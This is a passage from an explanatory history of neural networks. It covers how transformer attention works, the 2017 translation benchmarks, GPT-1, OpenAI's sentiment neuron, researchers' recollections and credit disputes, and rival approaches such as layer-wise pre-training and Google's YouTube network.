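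Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each product also has variance 1, and the sum of 64 products has variance 64. Typical scores are then around 8, the square root of 64. If two tokens have scores of 8 and 0, softmax gives the first a weight of 0.9997. The slope of softmax there is only 0.0003, so backpropagation passes back almost nothing and the network can barely learn to shift the weights. Dividing by 8 changes the scores to 1 and 0, the weight to 0.73 and the slope to 0.20, about 600 times larger. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why the division helped, but did not report results for their own model without it. An earlier comparison had found that unscaled dot products did worse with long keys.

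### Heads, layers and positions

A verb may need information from both its subject and its object, and a single weighted average would blur the two. The transformer therefore runs eight copies of attention, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices for queries, keys and values. It joins their eight outputs of 64 numbers into a list of 512 and multiplies this by another matrix. Because each head works with short lists, eight heads take about as much computation as one full-sized head.

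A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, expanding its 512 numbers to 2,048, applying a ReLU, and reducing them to 512 again. After the attention step, and again after the feed-forward step, the model adds the step's input to its output and rescales the result. The encoder has six such layers.

The decoder also has six layers, but they differ from the encoder's in two ways. Each has an extra attention step in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder, as in the Montreal system. The decoder's self-attention is also limited to earlier words of the translation. The program enforces this by setting the scores of later words to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

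Without further information, attention would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. The transformer therefore adds a position signal to each token's list at the start. For a token at position *p*, the entries are

sin(*p* / 10000^(2i/512)) and cos(*p* / 10000^(2i/512))

for *i* from 0 to 255. The waves repeat after anything from about 6 positions to about 63,000, so nearby positions have similar signals and distant ones usually differ. The designers hoped that this would make it easy to learn rules such as "look three words back", since the signal for a position three words away is a fixed linear transformation of the current one.

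Most of the parameters in the model from *Attention Is All You Need* are outside its attention layers. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, attention has about 19 million weights, the feed-forward networks have about 25 million, and the embeddings for the roughly 37,000 tokens have about 19 million.

### Why training needs no sequential pass

A recurrent network reads one word at a time, so it needs at least 40 steps for a 40-word sentence, however many arithmetic units the chip has. Self-attention relates all 40 words in a fixed number of steps. The decoder can also train on a whole sentence at once, because the correct translation is already available and attention weights of zero on later words prevent each position from using them. The transformer has to produce words one by one only when it translates new text.

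Self-attention also makes the distance between words matter less. A self-attention layer can pass information from the first of 40 words directly to the last, while a recurrent network has to preserve that information through 39 updates.

A drawback of self-attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. For *n* tokens, each represented by a list of *d* numbers, comparing all pairs takes on the order of n² × d operations, while a recurrent layer takes n × d². With 40 tokens and lists of 512 numbers, self-attention takes about 0.8 million operations and recurrence about 10.5 million, not counting the operations that produce the queries, keys and values. With 5,000 tokens, self-attention would need about ten times as many operations as recurrence. Translation therefore suited the new design because its sentences are short.

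### The 2017 results

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on public data from an annual translation contest, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. They used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The basic model, with 65 million parameters, trained for 100,000 steps in 12 hours. The larger model, with 213 million parameters, trained for 300,000 steps in three and a half days.

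The table compares them with their strongest rivals. GNMT was Google's recurrent system, ConvS2S was a convolutional one from Facebook, and MoE was a recurrent network with many subnetworks, only a few of which processed each word. An ensemble combines several trained networks, as AlexNet's winning entry did.

| System | German BLEU | German training FLOP | French BLEU | French training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
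| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, basic | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The cost of the basic model comes from a simple multiplication:

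8 chips × 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 43,200 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The speed is close to the chip's maximum, so the model probably used fewer operations than estimated. But the researchers estimated the computation for competing systems in the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair. For German, the basic transformer beat every earlier system with a third of the computation used by a single ConvS2S network and about a fiftieth of that used by the GNMT ensemble.

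The savings varied more than these figures suggest. On French, the basic model scored below all the rivals in the table. The large model needed about as much computation as a single GNMT network for German, and about a sixth as much as one for French. Epoch AI's estimate is far higher, with GNMT using about 900 times as much computation as the transformer, so the advantage depends heavily on which GNMT figure one accepts. The French result is also uncertain, because the paper's summary and results table give the large model a score of 41.8, but the main text gives 41.0, which would put it slightly behind both ensembles.

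BLEU scores from different papers are hard to compare. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored the same translations after splitting the text into words in several common ways. The score varied by 0.8 points for English to German and by as much as 1.8 for German to English. Ignoring capitalization added about another half a point for English to German and more than a point for German to English. Researchers were also using two versions of the 2014 English-German test, one with about 10% fewer sentences, often without saying which. Post could not determine exactly which scoring settings the Montreal group or *Attention Is All You Need* had used.

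The basic transformer's 0.9-point lead over the best German ensemble is therefore weak evidence of better translation. The large model's 2.0-point lead is more convincing. The saving in computation compared with the ensembles is too large for differences in scoring to explain.

The researchers also tested the transformer on parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure. With only 40,000 training sentences and little tuning, it scored 91.3, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network and 91.7 for the best specialized parser trained on the same data. This was early evidence that the design was useful beyond translation.

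### Which parts mattered

The group changed the basic model in 18 ways and tested each version on a separate set of German sentences, where the basic model scored 25.8. The table shows the most informative changes.

| Change to the basic model | BLEU | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 | −0.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 | −0.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 | −0.7 |
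| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 | −2.1 |
| Eight layers | 25.5 | −0.3 |
| Lists of 256 numbers per token instead of 512 | 24.5 | −1.3 |
| Lists of 1,024 numbers per token | 26.0 | +0.2 |
| Feed-forward networks twice as wide | 26.2 | +0.4 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | −1.2 |
| Learned position signals instead of sine waves | 25.7 | −0.1 |

Removing dropout, which AlexNet had already used, lowered the translation score more than reducing eight heads to one. The sine waves made almost no difference. Larger models generally did better, but the version with eight layers scored slightly lower than the basic one even though it predicted the reference translations slightly better. Differences of about 0.3 are therefore probably noise, and the group did not report repeated runs that would show how much scores vary by chance.

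None of the model variants tested in "Attention Is All You Need" restored recurrence while keeping everything else the same. The transformer also differed from competing models in its training schedule, in how it split words and in its use of several techniques to reduce memorization. The paper therefore shows that the complete system worked well and trained quickly, but not how much of the improvement came from replacing recurrence with attention.

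The final run of the basic model took 96 chip-hours, compared with 252 on slower chips for the longest run in Montreal. But that leaves out the experiments that led up to it. At 12 hours each, the 18 variations alone would have taken nine days on the same machine, and according to the paper's note on contributions, Niki Parmar tuned and tested "countless model variants".

### OpenAI's sentiment neuron

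Training a network to translate requires sentences that people have already translated. Ordinary text is far more plentiful, and a network can train on it by predicting what comes next, since the text itself contains the answer. It was unclear whether such a network would learn anything useful for other tasks.

Two months before the transformer paper, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, published an encouraging result in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews to read one character at a time and predict the next. The network had a single layer of 4,096 units and roughly as many parameters as there were reviews. One pass through the data took a month on four Nvidia Titan X cards.

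The researchers then kept the network fixed and used the 4,096 values it produced after reading a text as input to a simple classifier. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from movie reviews, the classifier distinguished positive from negative opinions with 91.8% accuracy. The previous best, an average of 30 networks, had reached 90.2%. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 11 labeled sentences to match a convolutional network trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the average of 30 networks.

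The classifier's training method pushed unneeded weights toward zero, and the group noticed that it relied on very few units. One of them captured sentiment almost by itself. With a simple threshold, this single unit correctly classified 92.3% of a set of longer movie reviews, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high value, the network generated mostly favorable reviews, and at a low value it generated mostly unfavorable ones. They wrote that they were "very surprised" that predicting characters had led the network to learn sentiment.

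The result was narrow. Radford and colleagues had chosen product reviews because they resembled the test material. On reviews of businesses, accuracy leveled off after about ten labeled examples, and with all 598,000 examples the network scored slightly below a simple method that counted short word sequences. The network also did poorly at judging whether descriptions of pictures had similar meanings.

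### From translator to text predictor

The transformer of 2017 still needed a source text and a target text. Liu, Saleh and colleagues removed the distinction between source and target in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018). The group included two of the transformer's designers. They wanted to generate the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its title, the sources it cites and web search results. These inputs could be thousands of tokens long, and the standard transformer failed to learn from inputs of 2,000 tokens.

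To solve this, they dropped the encoder, which removed almost half the parameters. They joined the source material and the article into one long text with a separator between them, and trained the decoder to predict each token from those before it. To write a new article, the program gives the model the source material and the separator, and the model continues the text. This version could train on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens before a 16-gigabyte chip ran out of memory.

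Its summaries were not clearly better. On ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the real article, it scored 33.6 with 4,000 tokens of input, while the standard transformer scored 34.2 with 500. A version that used less memory handled 11,000 tokens and scored up to 37.9. The best score was 38.8, with 7,500 tokens and an extra layer of specialized subnetworks. An LSTM with attention scored only 12.7, but it had just two layers of 128 units, so this was a poor test of recurrence. The more lasting contribution was the format, which let the same model be used for any task written as a text followed by its continuation.

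### GPT-1

In June 2018 OpenAI combined this decoder with the idea behind the sentiment neuron. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the resulting model, now known as GPT-1, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, and has about 116 million parameters. It reads up to 512 tokens at a time.

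Training had two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, making 100 passes through them. The researchers chose books because they contain long stretches of connected text. In the second stage, fine-tuning, they added one small output layer and continued training on labeled examples of a particular task, usually for only three passes.

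"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" (2018) rewrote each task as a single text so that the model could stay the same. For a pair of sentences, it put a separator between them. For a multiple-choice question, it joined the passage and the question to each possible answer, and the model scored each version.

| Test | Task | Previous best | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | Choose the right ending for a story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
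| RACE | Answer school reading-comprehension questions | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| CoLA | Tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| SNLI | Compare two sentences | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| SST-2 | Judge the sentiment of movie-review sentences | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| RTE | Compare two sentences, with few training examples | 61.7 | 56.0 |

The model set records on 9 of 12 datasets, even though many of the earlier records belonged to systems designed for a single task. On SNLI it scored about three points above the 2016 attention network. It did not beat the record on movie reviews, which was held by the same kind of character-reading LSTM that contained the sentiment neuron.

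The group also measured how much each part contributed to the model's average score on eight tasks. The full model scored 74.7. Replacing the transformer with a pre-trained LSTM reduced this to 69.1, and keeping the transformer but skipping pre-training reduced it to 59.9. Pre-training therefore mattered more than the transformer. The LSTM had only one layer, so some of its 5.6-point deficit may have been due to its size.

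Pre-training GPT-1 took a month on eight graphics cards. OpenAI estimated the total at 0.96 petaflop-days, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming that the cards ran at a third of their maximum speed. "Attention Is All You Need", the transformer paper, assumed that its cards ran at close to their maximum speed. By that method, GPT-1's total would be about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 11 times that of the paper's large translation model.

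The researchers also tried the model on some tasks without any fine-tuning. To classify a movie review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. This was right about 80% of the time. On reading comprehension, the same approach did worse than a simple word-matching method, but scores rose steadily on all the tasks they tried as pre-training went on. OpenAI saw "significant room for improvement" from more computation and data, because better prediction had gone along with better results on other tasks and the group had used only one machine and about five gigabytes of text.

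## What the researchers remember: motives, doubts and chance

Published papers seldom explain why someone tried an experiment, who advised against it or how close it came to failing, so historians depend on what the researchers said later. Most of these accounts date from 2023 or after, when the people giving them were famous and several ran AI companies. Interviewers also rarely seek out people whose experiments failed, though they may have similar stories of ignoring skeptics.

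### The graph that convinced Andrew Ng

Ng's Stanford group had trained large networks on a graphics card in 2009. In a December 2024 letter, *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, he recalled that small experiments had convinced him that larger networks would bring major progress. He wrote that if he had to pick a single reason for starting Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, it would be one graph by his colleagues Adam Coates and Honglak Lee. He also recalled that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio had advised him to invent algorithms instead of pursuing larger networks.

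The graph comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10, the set of small color photographs that Krizhevsky also used. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Cut random patches of 6 by 6 pixels from the training images, even out their brightness and contrast, and remove the correlations between neighboring pixels.
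2. Learn a chosen number of features from these patches without using any labels.
3. Compute the features at all 729 positions in an image and add them up within each quarter of it.
4. Train a support vector machine on these totals, this time with labels.

The group compared several ways of doing the second step. The simplest, K-means, finds typical patches by assigning every training patch to the nearest typical patch, replacing each typical patch with the average of those assigned to it, and repeating. In the version that worked best, each feature measures how much closer than average a new patch is to one typical patch, and is 0 if it is no closer. If the distances to three typical patches are 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4 and the features are 2, 0 and 0.

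The graph shows that accuracy generally rose as the number of features increased from 100 to 1,600, whichever method had learned them. The table gives the final test results. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and a restricted Boltzmann machine is the building block of the deep belief networks that Ng's group had trained earlier.

| Method | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
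| K-means, nearest typical patch only | 1,600 | 68.6% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1,600 | 72.4% |
| Autoencoder | 1,600 | 73.4% |
| K-means, with distances | 1,600 | 77.9% |
| K-means, with distances | 4,000 | 79.6% |
| Best earlier result, a network with two layers | not given | 78.9% |

Coates and his colleagues concluded that the number of features may matter more than the learning algorithm or the number of layers. In a 2010 workshop version, they had written only that it may matter as much. The table fits the weaker claim better. At 1,600 features, the choice of method changed accuracy by up to 9.3 points, while using 2.5 times as many features added 1.7 points.

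Every system in the experiment had a single layer of features, so the graph contains no evidence about deep networks. One reader drew the opposite lesson from Ng's and, in a December 2010 blog post, *NIPS 2010* (2010), called the paper "The Deep Learning Killer" because a single layer had matched the best deep networks. To argue from the graph for large deep networks, Ng had to assume that they would benefit from size in the same way. He was right, and by 2012 Krizhevsky's four-layer network had an error of 11% on these photographs, about half that of the best K-means system.

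The dates partly support Ng's account. The workshop version fits his memory of presenting the graph in 2010. But his group had already trained a network with 96 million parameters by 2009, so the graph must have strengthened a belief he already held. Ng (2013) uses the graph to argue for scale in his *Deep Learning* slides, but Google Brain was well under way by then.

The same slides describe the team's best-known early experiment, a network with 1.15 billion parameters that learned from 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. Training took a week on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. After further training with labels, the network correctly classified 19.2% of test images into about 20,000 ImageNet categories, twice the previous best of 9.5%. Ng had foreseen the value of size, but AlexNet soon produced much more influential results with labeled images and two gaming cards.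 Bengio's advice also looks better in hindsight than the story suggests, since his own laboratory later developed attention, a new algorithm that needed only one card.

### What the others did not foresee

Bahdanau described the origin of attention in an email to Andrej Karpathy, which Karpathy published in December 2024. Bahdanau wrote that he had not foreseen that attention could become the core operation of a network. He had wanted to fix a particular weakness in translation. His 2014 paper supports this, since it presents attention as a way for a recurrent decoder to find the relevant source words.

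Geoffrey Hinton kept working on neural networks through decades of skepticism, but by his own account he misjudged several of the steps that made them successful. In an interview with Tom Mitchell for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's podcast *Machine Learning*, he said he had withdrawn as an author of the 1986 books that spread backpropagation. At the time he thought backpropagation was a "silly idea" compared with Boltzmann machines, a kind of network he had helped invent.

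He also said that he "didn't really want to work on" ImageNet. Ilya Sutskever saw that a network trained with backpropagation would win the contest. According to Hinton, Yann LeCun had seen this too, but the students and postdocs he asked all declined. Even after AlexNet won, Hinton's group did not really expect neural networks to work for language. Fei-Fei Li, who built ImageNet, also failed to foresee how well neural networks would work. In her memoir, quoted by Understanding AI, she wrote that most of her field saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

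Hinton's memory for details is imperfect. He told Mitchell that his 1986 family-tree network had 104 training examples and eight test examples, but the paper reports 100 and four. His recollections can still fill gaps in the papers. The AlexNet paper gives no error rate without dropout, but Hinton remembers that dropout helped by "about one percent". If that is right, dropout explains only a small part of AlexNet's lead, and more of it must come from the network's size, design and training data.

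### Hinton's request for a free card

In Sana Labs' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2024 interview, Hinton said that a former student had suggested graphics cards to him in about 2006, because neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication. His group bought gaming cards and found that they made training about 30 times faster. At the NIPS machine learning conference in 2009, he told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, and then wrote to the company asking for a free one.

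He has given different accounts of Nvidia's answer. "They said no," he told the *New Yorker*, and he told Mitchell that the company had declined. In the Sana interview he began the same way and then corrected himself: "They just didn't reply." The correction is probably accurate, because it makes the story less dramatic. If so, the episode is much weaker evidence of doubts at Nvidia, since a large company can easily overlook an email.

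Hinton's CV at the University of Toronto confirms that he gave a named lecture at the 2009 conference. He remembers its subject as speech recognition, but the title, "Deep Learning with Multiplicative Interactions", mentions neither that nor graphics cards, so it can't confirm what he told the audience. Years later, when Jensen Huang spoke in Toronto, Hinton reminded him of the request, and Huang gave him one of Nvidia's newest cards.

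### How the transformer team came together

Jakob Uszkoreit began thinking about self-attention around 2014. The first experiments, which led to the 2016 paper on comparing sentences, used very short texts. The experiments worked, but his co-authors then left to apply the method to Google's search and advertising, while Uszkoreit wanted to try something bigger and spent months looking for people to join him.

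Many colleagues doubted his plan because it discarded the recurrent networks that everyone was using. His father, a well-known computational linguist, was not convinced either. Mat Kelcey, a colleague at Google, told team member Llion Jones that he wasn't sure it would work, and now calls this the worst prediction of his life. The doubt was reasonable at the time, since the 2016 network had ignored word order and translation depends on it.

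Uszkoreit found his first partner, Illia Polosukhin, over lunch in a Google café in 2016. Polosukhin needed a fast way to answer search questions and complained that his project was going badly. Ashish Vaswani heard about the idea and joined them, and others followed. Their early model translated about as well as an LSTM, but Uszkoreit said "it wasn't better".

In early 2017, Noam Shazeer walked past a colleague's desk and overheard Vaswani and Niki Parmar discussing self-attention. He found recurrent networks irritating and offered to help. He wrote his own version of the code, and the results improved sharply. The team had until May 19 to submit a paper to the year's main conference.

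The 2017 paper's note on contributions supports much of this account but divides the credit differently. It credits Shazeer with proposing the scaled dot products, the multiple heads and the position signals, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, an intern, with much of the software that replaced the team's earlier code and improved its results. It is hard to tell from the team's tests which of Shazeer's changes mattered most, because none of the tests left out the scaling. Uszkoreit attributes Shazeer's effect largely to careful implementation, which such tests don't measure.

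Shazeer overheard the conversation by chance, but this was not very unlikely, since he worked in the same building and had just led the work on MoE, one of the recurrent translation systems that the transformer would beat. He would probably have heard about the project within months anyway. It is much less certain that the team would have met its deadline without him, or kept going after missing it.

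The team also found parts of the design by trial and error. At a 2024 reunion reported by NVIDIA, Jones recalled that they had begun removing pieces of the model, expecting it to do worse, but "to our surprise it started getting better". The paper leaves this out and describes changes to the finished model, most of which made it worse because the team had already removed the pieces that didn't help.

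Another memory could explain why the paper gives two different English-French scores for the large model. Parmar said the last English-French result arrived about five minutes before the team submitted the paper, so someone may have updated the score in a hurry and missed one place.

Gomez said at the reunion that the team had wanted from "day zero" to build a model for every kind of data. Documents from the time support this. An early design document described self-attention for "various tasks", and in the 2017 paper the team announced plans for images, audio and video. But they did not propose training on ordinary text as a way to give a model many language skills. Shazeer came closer when he suggested to Google executives that the company replace its search index with a huge transformer, an idea that even Kaiser thought was ridiculous. At OpenAI, Sutskever, who knew the team from his time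 at Google, suggested that Alec Radford work with the new design, which led to GPT-1.

### Ideas that several people had

Chance also played a part in the invention of attention. According to Bahdanau's email, he had five weeks left in an internship in Montreal, and his first plan was too complicated to finish in time. It used two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation. He tried simpler versions until he thought of letting the network learn where to look in the source sentence, which worked on the first attempt.

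Bahdanau nevertheless doubts that he was needed for this. He calls attention a "nearly obvious" idea that required graphics cards fast enough for people to take such research seriously. His own experiments make this plausible, since each main run took about 110 hours on one card. On a processor 10 to 20 times slower, as in 2009, a single run would have taken between six weeks and three months, longer than the rest of his internship.

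Better evidence comes from Alex Graves and two colleagues at DeepMind, a London AI company. In October 2014, about seven weeks after the Montreal paper, they published the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory. It reads the rows of this memory in essentially the same way that Bahdanau's network reads source words. They wanted it to learn simple programs, such as copying and sorting, rather than to translate. Seven weeks is very little time to read about an idea and build such a system around it, so the two groups almost certainly worked independently. Both did draw on Graves's 2013 handwriting network, which the Montreal paper cites.

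The earlier history has similar cases. Linnainmaa, Werbos and the San Diego group each arrived at backpropagation. A group at Microsoft and one in Seoul put neural networks on graphics cards within weeks of each other. The evidence is weaker for the transformer. Facebook's ConvS2S, published a month earlier, also translated without recurrence. Others therefore had the same goal, but they reached it with convolution.

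These coincidences support the view that the ideas would have appeared anyway more strongly than anyone's opinion does, but they don't show when. Backpropagation existed for 16 years before it changed neural network research, and a delay of even a few years might have given another method time to become the standard.

### Disputes over credit

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked with Cireşan in Lugano, has argued for years that the field gives his laboratory too little credit. One of his claims is that he published a kind of transformer in 1991. His system had two networks. The slow one learned in the usual way, and for each new input it changed the weights of the fast one. In modern terms, the slow network produces a key *k* and a value *v* for each item and adds their product to the fast network's weight matrix:

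W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by a query *q* gives

Wq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q)

Each value is weighted by the dot product of its key and the query. Schmidhuber and two colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this is the transformer's attention formula without the softmax and scaling.

The mathematical claim is correct, but the 1991 system lacks softmax, which lets a network give almost all the weight to one item. The system also has to store everything in a matrix of fixed size. With keys of 64 numbers, it can keep at most 64 items fully separate, because no more than 64 such keys can all have dot products of zero with one another. A transformer avoids this limit by keeping every key and value. Bahdanau had set out to remove a similar limit.

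In his interview with Mitchell, Hinton said he had used fast weights in 1973, then added that Schmidhuber had invented them in "nineteen ninety, something". He was probably joking, given the order of the dates. He was more direct about backpropagation, saying that his group "didn't invent it" but showed that it could learn useful representations. This is a common reply to priority claims, and it gives the credit to whoever made an idea work.

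That reply doesn't settle Schmidhuber's other claim, about DanNet, because DanNet did work. It won four image contests before AlexNet, using the same main ingredients. The usual answer is that AlexNet changed other researchers' minds by succeeding on a far larger and harder set of photographs. The AlexNet paper cites the Lugano group's work, but Hinton told Mitchell that it was LeCun who had already shown that such networks could handle real images. Krizhevsky had also written his first convolution program for graphics cards in 2009, two years before DanNet's first win, so he did not need DanNet to start him on that work.

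## Approaches of the same years that stalled

The evidence so far comes mostly from projects that succeeded, which makes it hard to tell why they did. A proposed cause of success has to be more common among the successes than among the failures. Suppose 18 of 20 famous research teams ignored skeptical colleagues, and so did 900 of 1,000 forgotten teams. The share is 90% in both groups, so there is no sign that ignoring skeptics helped.

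Rival approaches from the same years are an imperfect comparison group because only those that looked promising are well documented, and there are too few of them for statistical analysis.

### Pre-training one layer at a time

From 2006 until about 2012, many experts thought that deep networks needed a special preparation called unsupervised pre-training:

1. Train the first layer on unlabeled examples until its outputs contain enough information to reconstruct its inputs.
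2. Keep that layer fixed and train the next layer on its outputs in the same way. Repeat for each further layer.
3. Add an output layer and train the whole network on labeled examples with backpropagation.

The deep belief networks that Raina's group trained on a graphics card in 2009 used unsupervised pre-training. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, wrote that before 2006 nobody appeared to have trained deep networks successfully. Convolutional networks were the main exception, and pre-training seemed to help even them. A lecture slide, *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*, compares two convolutional networks that learned from an extra 600,000 distorted digits. The network trained with backpropagation alone had an error of 0.49%, and the one that was also pre-trained had an error of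 0.39%, a record at the time.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, trained 400 networks from different random starting weights and 400 from pre-trained ones. When two networks fitted the training digits equally well, the pre-trained one did better on new digits. Pre-training thus seemed mainly to protect against memorization, a benefit that normally shrinks with more data. But the advantage did not disappear when the group trained networks on a stream of 10 million distorted digits.

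Cireşan's group set its 2010 digit record with plain backpropagation. A year later, a direct comparison explained much of the disagreement over pre-training. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, trained networks with and without pre-training, using either ReLUs or the S-shaped function tanh. The table shows the networks' test errors.

| Dataset | Training images | ReLU, plain | ReLU, pre-trained | Tanh, plain | Tanh, pre-trained |
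|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 1.43% | 1.20% | 1.57% | 1.16% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50.86% | 49.96% | 52.62% | 50.79% |
| NORB toys | 233,000 | 16.40% | 16.46% | 19.29% | 17.66% |
| Distorted characters | 82 million | 32.64% | 32.86% | 36.46% | 35.89% |

Pre-training helped tanh networks on all four datasets, even the one with 82 million images, which fits what Erhan's group had found. It helped ReLU networks only on the two small datasets. Pre-training had looked essential partly because researchers were comparing it with networks that used a poor activation function.

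Expert opinion on pre-training changed slowly. Although Bengio was one of the three researchers behind this comparison, he still advised in *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) that pre-training usually gives better results on new examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they left it out of AlexNet only to keep the experiments simple, "even though we expect that it will help". After AlexNet won, the review *Representation Learning* (2012) reported that pre-training brought little or no improvement when researchers had many labels and trained for long enough. It also raised the question of why nobody had discovered this earlier.

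The number of labels mattered most. Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, pre-trained convolutional networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and varied how many of them had labels. Pre-training raised accuracy by 4.1 points from 44.3% with 1,000 labels, but lowered it by 0.7 points from 80.2% with all 50,000. The small loss is uncertain, because pre-training still gained 0.9 points with all the labels in another comparison, which also shifted the training images. But the benefit shrank sharply in both comparisons, and the extra labels alone raised accuracy by 36 points.

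Pre-training stalled in image recognition because ImageNet had supplied the labels. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), it had already revived interest in deep networks and led to record results in speech recognition in 2009, and by 2012 descendants of the 2009 system were running on Android phones. GPT-1 later returned to the general idea but trained all its layers together to predict text. It had far more unlabeled text than labeled examples, the situation in which Paine's group found the largest gains from pre-training.

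### Google's network on 16,000 processor cores

The YouTube experiment by Ng's team at Google was the most expensive test of learning without labels. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) trained a nine-layer network to reconstruct single frames from 10 million videos, one from each. Each neuron in the first layer took input from a window of 18 by 18 pixels, as in a convolutional network, but neurons at different positions did not share weights.

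Each copy of the network ran on 169 machines. The team trained five copies on different parts of the data, and the copies exchanged weights through central servers. Training without labels took three days.

The team then looked for neurons that responded to particular objects. The best face neuron distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When the team retrained the network without the frames that had detectable faces, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from the videos. Other neurons responded to cats and human bodies.

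To teach the network ImageNet's categories, the team trained it further on labeled images, which took a week on 2,000 machines. The table gives the share of images classified correctly on the first guess. Krizhevsky's group tested a version of AlexNet with one extra layer on the same 10,000-category collection, but the two groups split the images differently between training and testing.

| Method | About 10,000 categories | About 20,000 categories |
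|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google's network, labels only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google's network, pre-trained without labels | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| AlexNet with an extra layer | 32.6% | not reported |

Ng's 2013 slides give 19.2% for 20,000 categories, which is either a later result or a mix-up of the two columns. Either way, two gaming graphics cards produced a much better classifier than a thousand or more machines had. Learning from unlabeled images added only 2 to 3 percentage points.

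The most likely reason for AlexNet's lead is its design, especially its shared weights. Le's group had considered separate weights an advantage because they let the network learn to ignore changes other than position. AlexNet also used dropout. Nobody tested these differences one at a time on the Google network, so their individual effects are unknown.

### The same experiment on three machines

A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, reproduced the face experiment with graphics cards. Their main obstacle was communication between machines. A card could compute the adjustments for 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but sending those weights to another machine over an ordinary network took at least eight seconds. They therefore used InfiniBand, a connection common in supercomputers, which at its maximum speed could make the same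 transfer in about a seventh of a second.

They also changed the network to suit the chips. Their first program reached 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the neurons into blocks, with all the neurons in a block taking input from the same window of the image. This turned the calculation into ordinary matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion operations per second.

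With these changes, three machines with four gaming cards each could train a network of more than a billion weights in a couple of days. The group used all 16 of its machines for a network about six times larger. The table shows the accuracy of the best neuron for each object.

| Object | Always answering "no" | 1.8 billion weights | 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
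| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The larger network did worse on all three. Tuning improved it slightly, and the group suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms. Cheap hardware had removed the cost problem, but the method was still not competitive.

### Neural Turing Machines and memory networks

The Neural Turing Machine is a neural network that can write to its memory as well as read from it. At each step, a controller network uses attention weights to choose which rows of the memory to read and write. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves's group at DeepMind tested whether the machine could learn simple programs from examples of their inputs and outputs.

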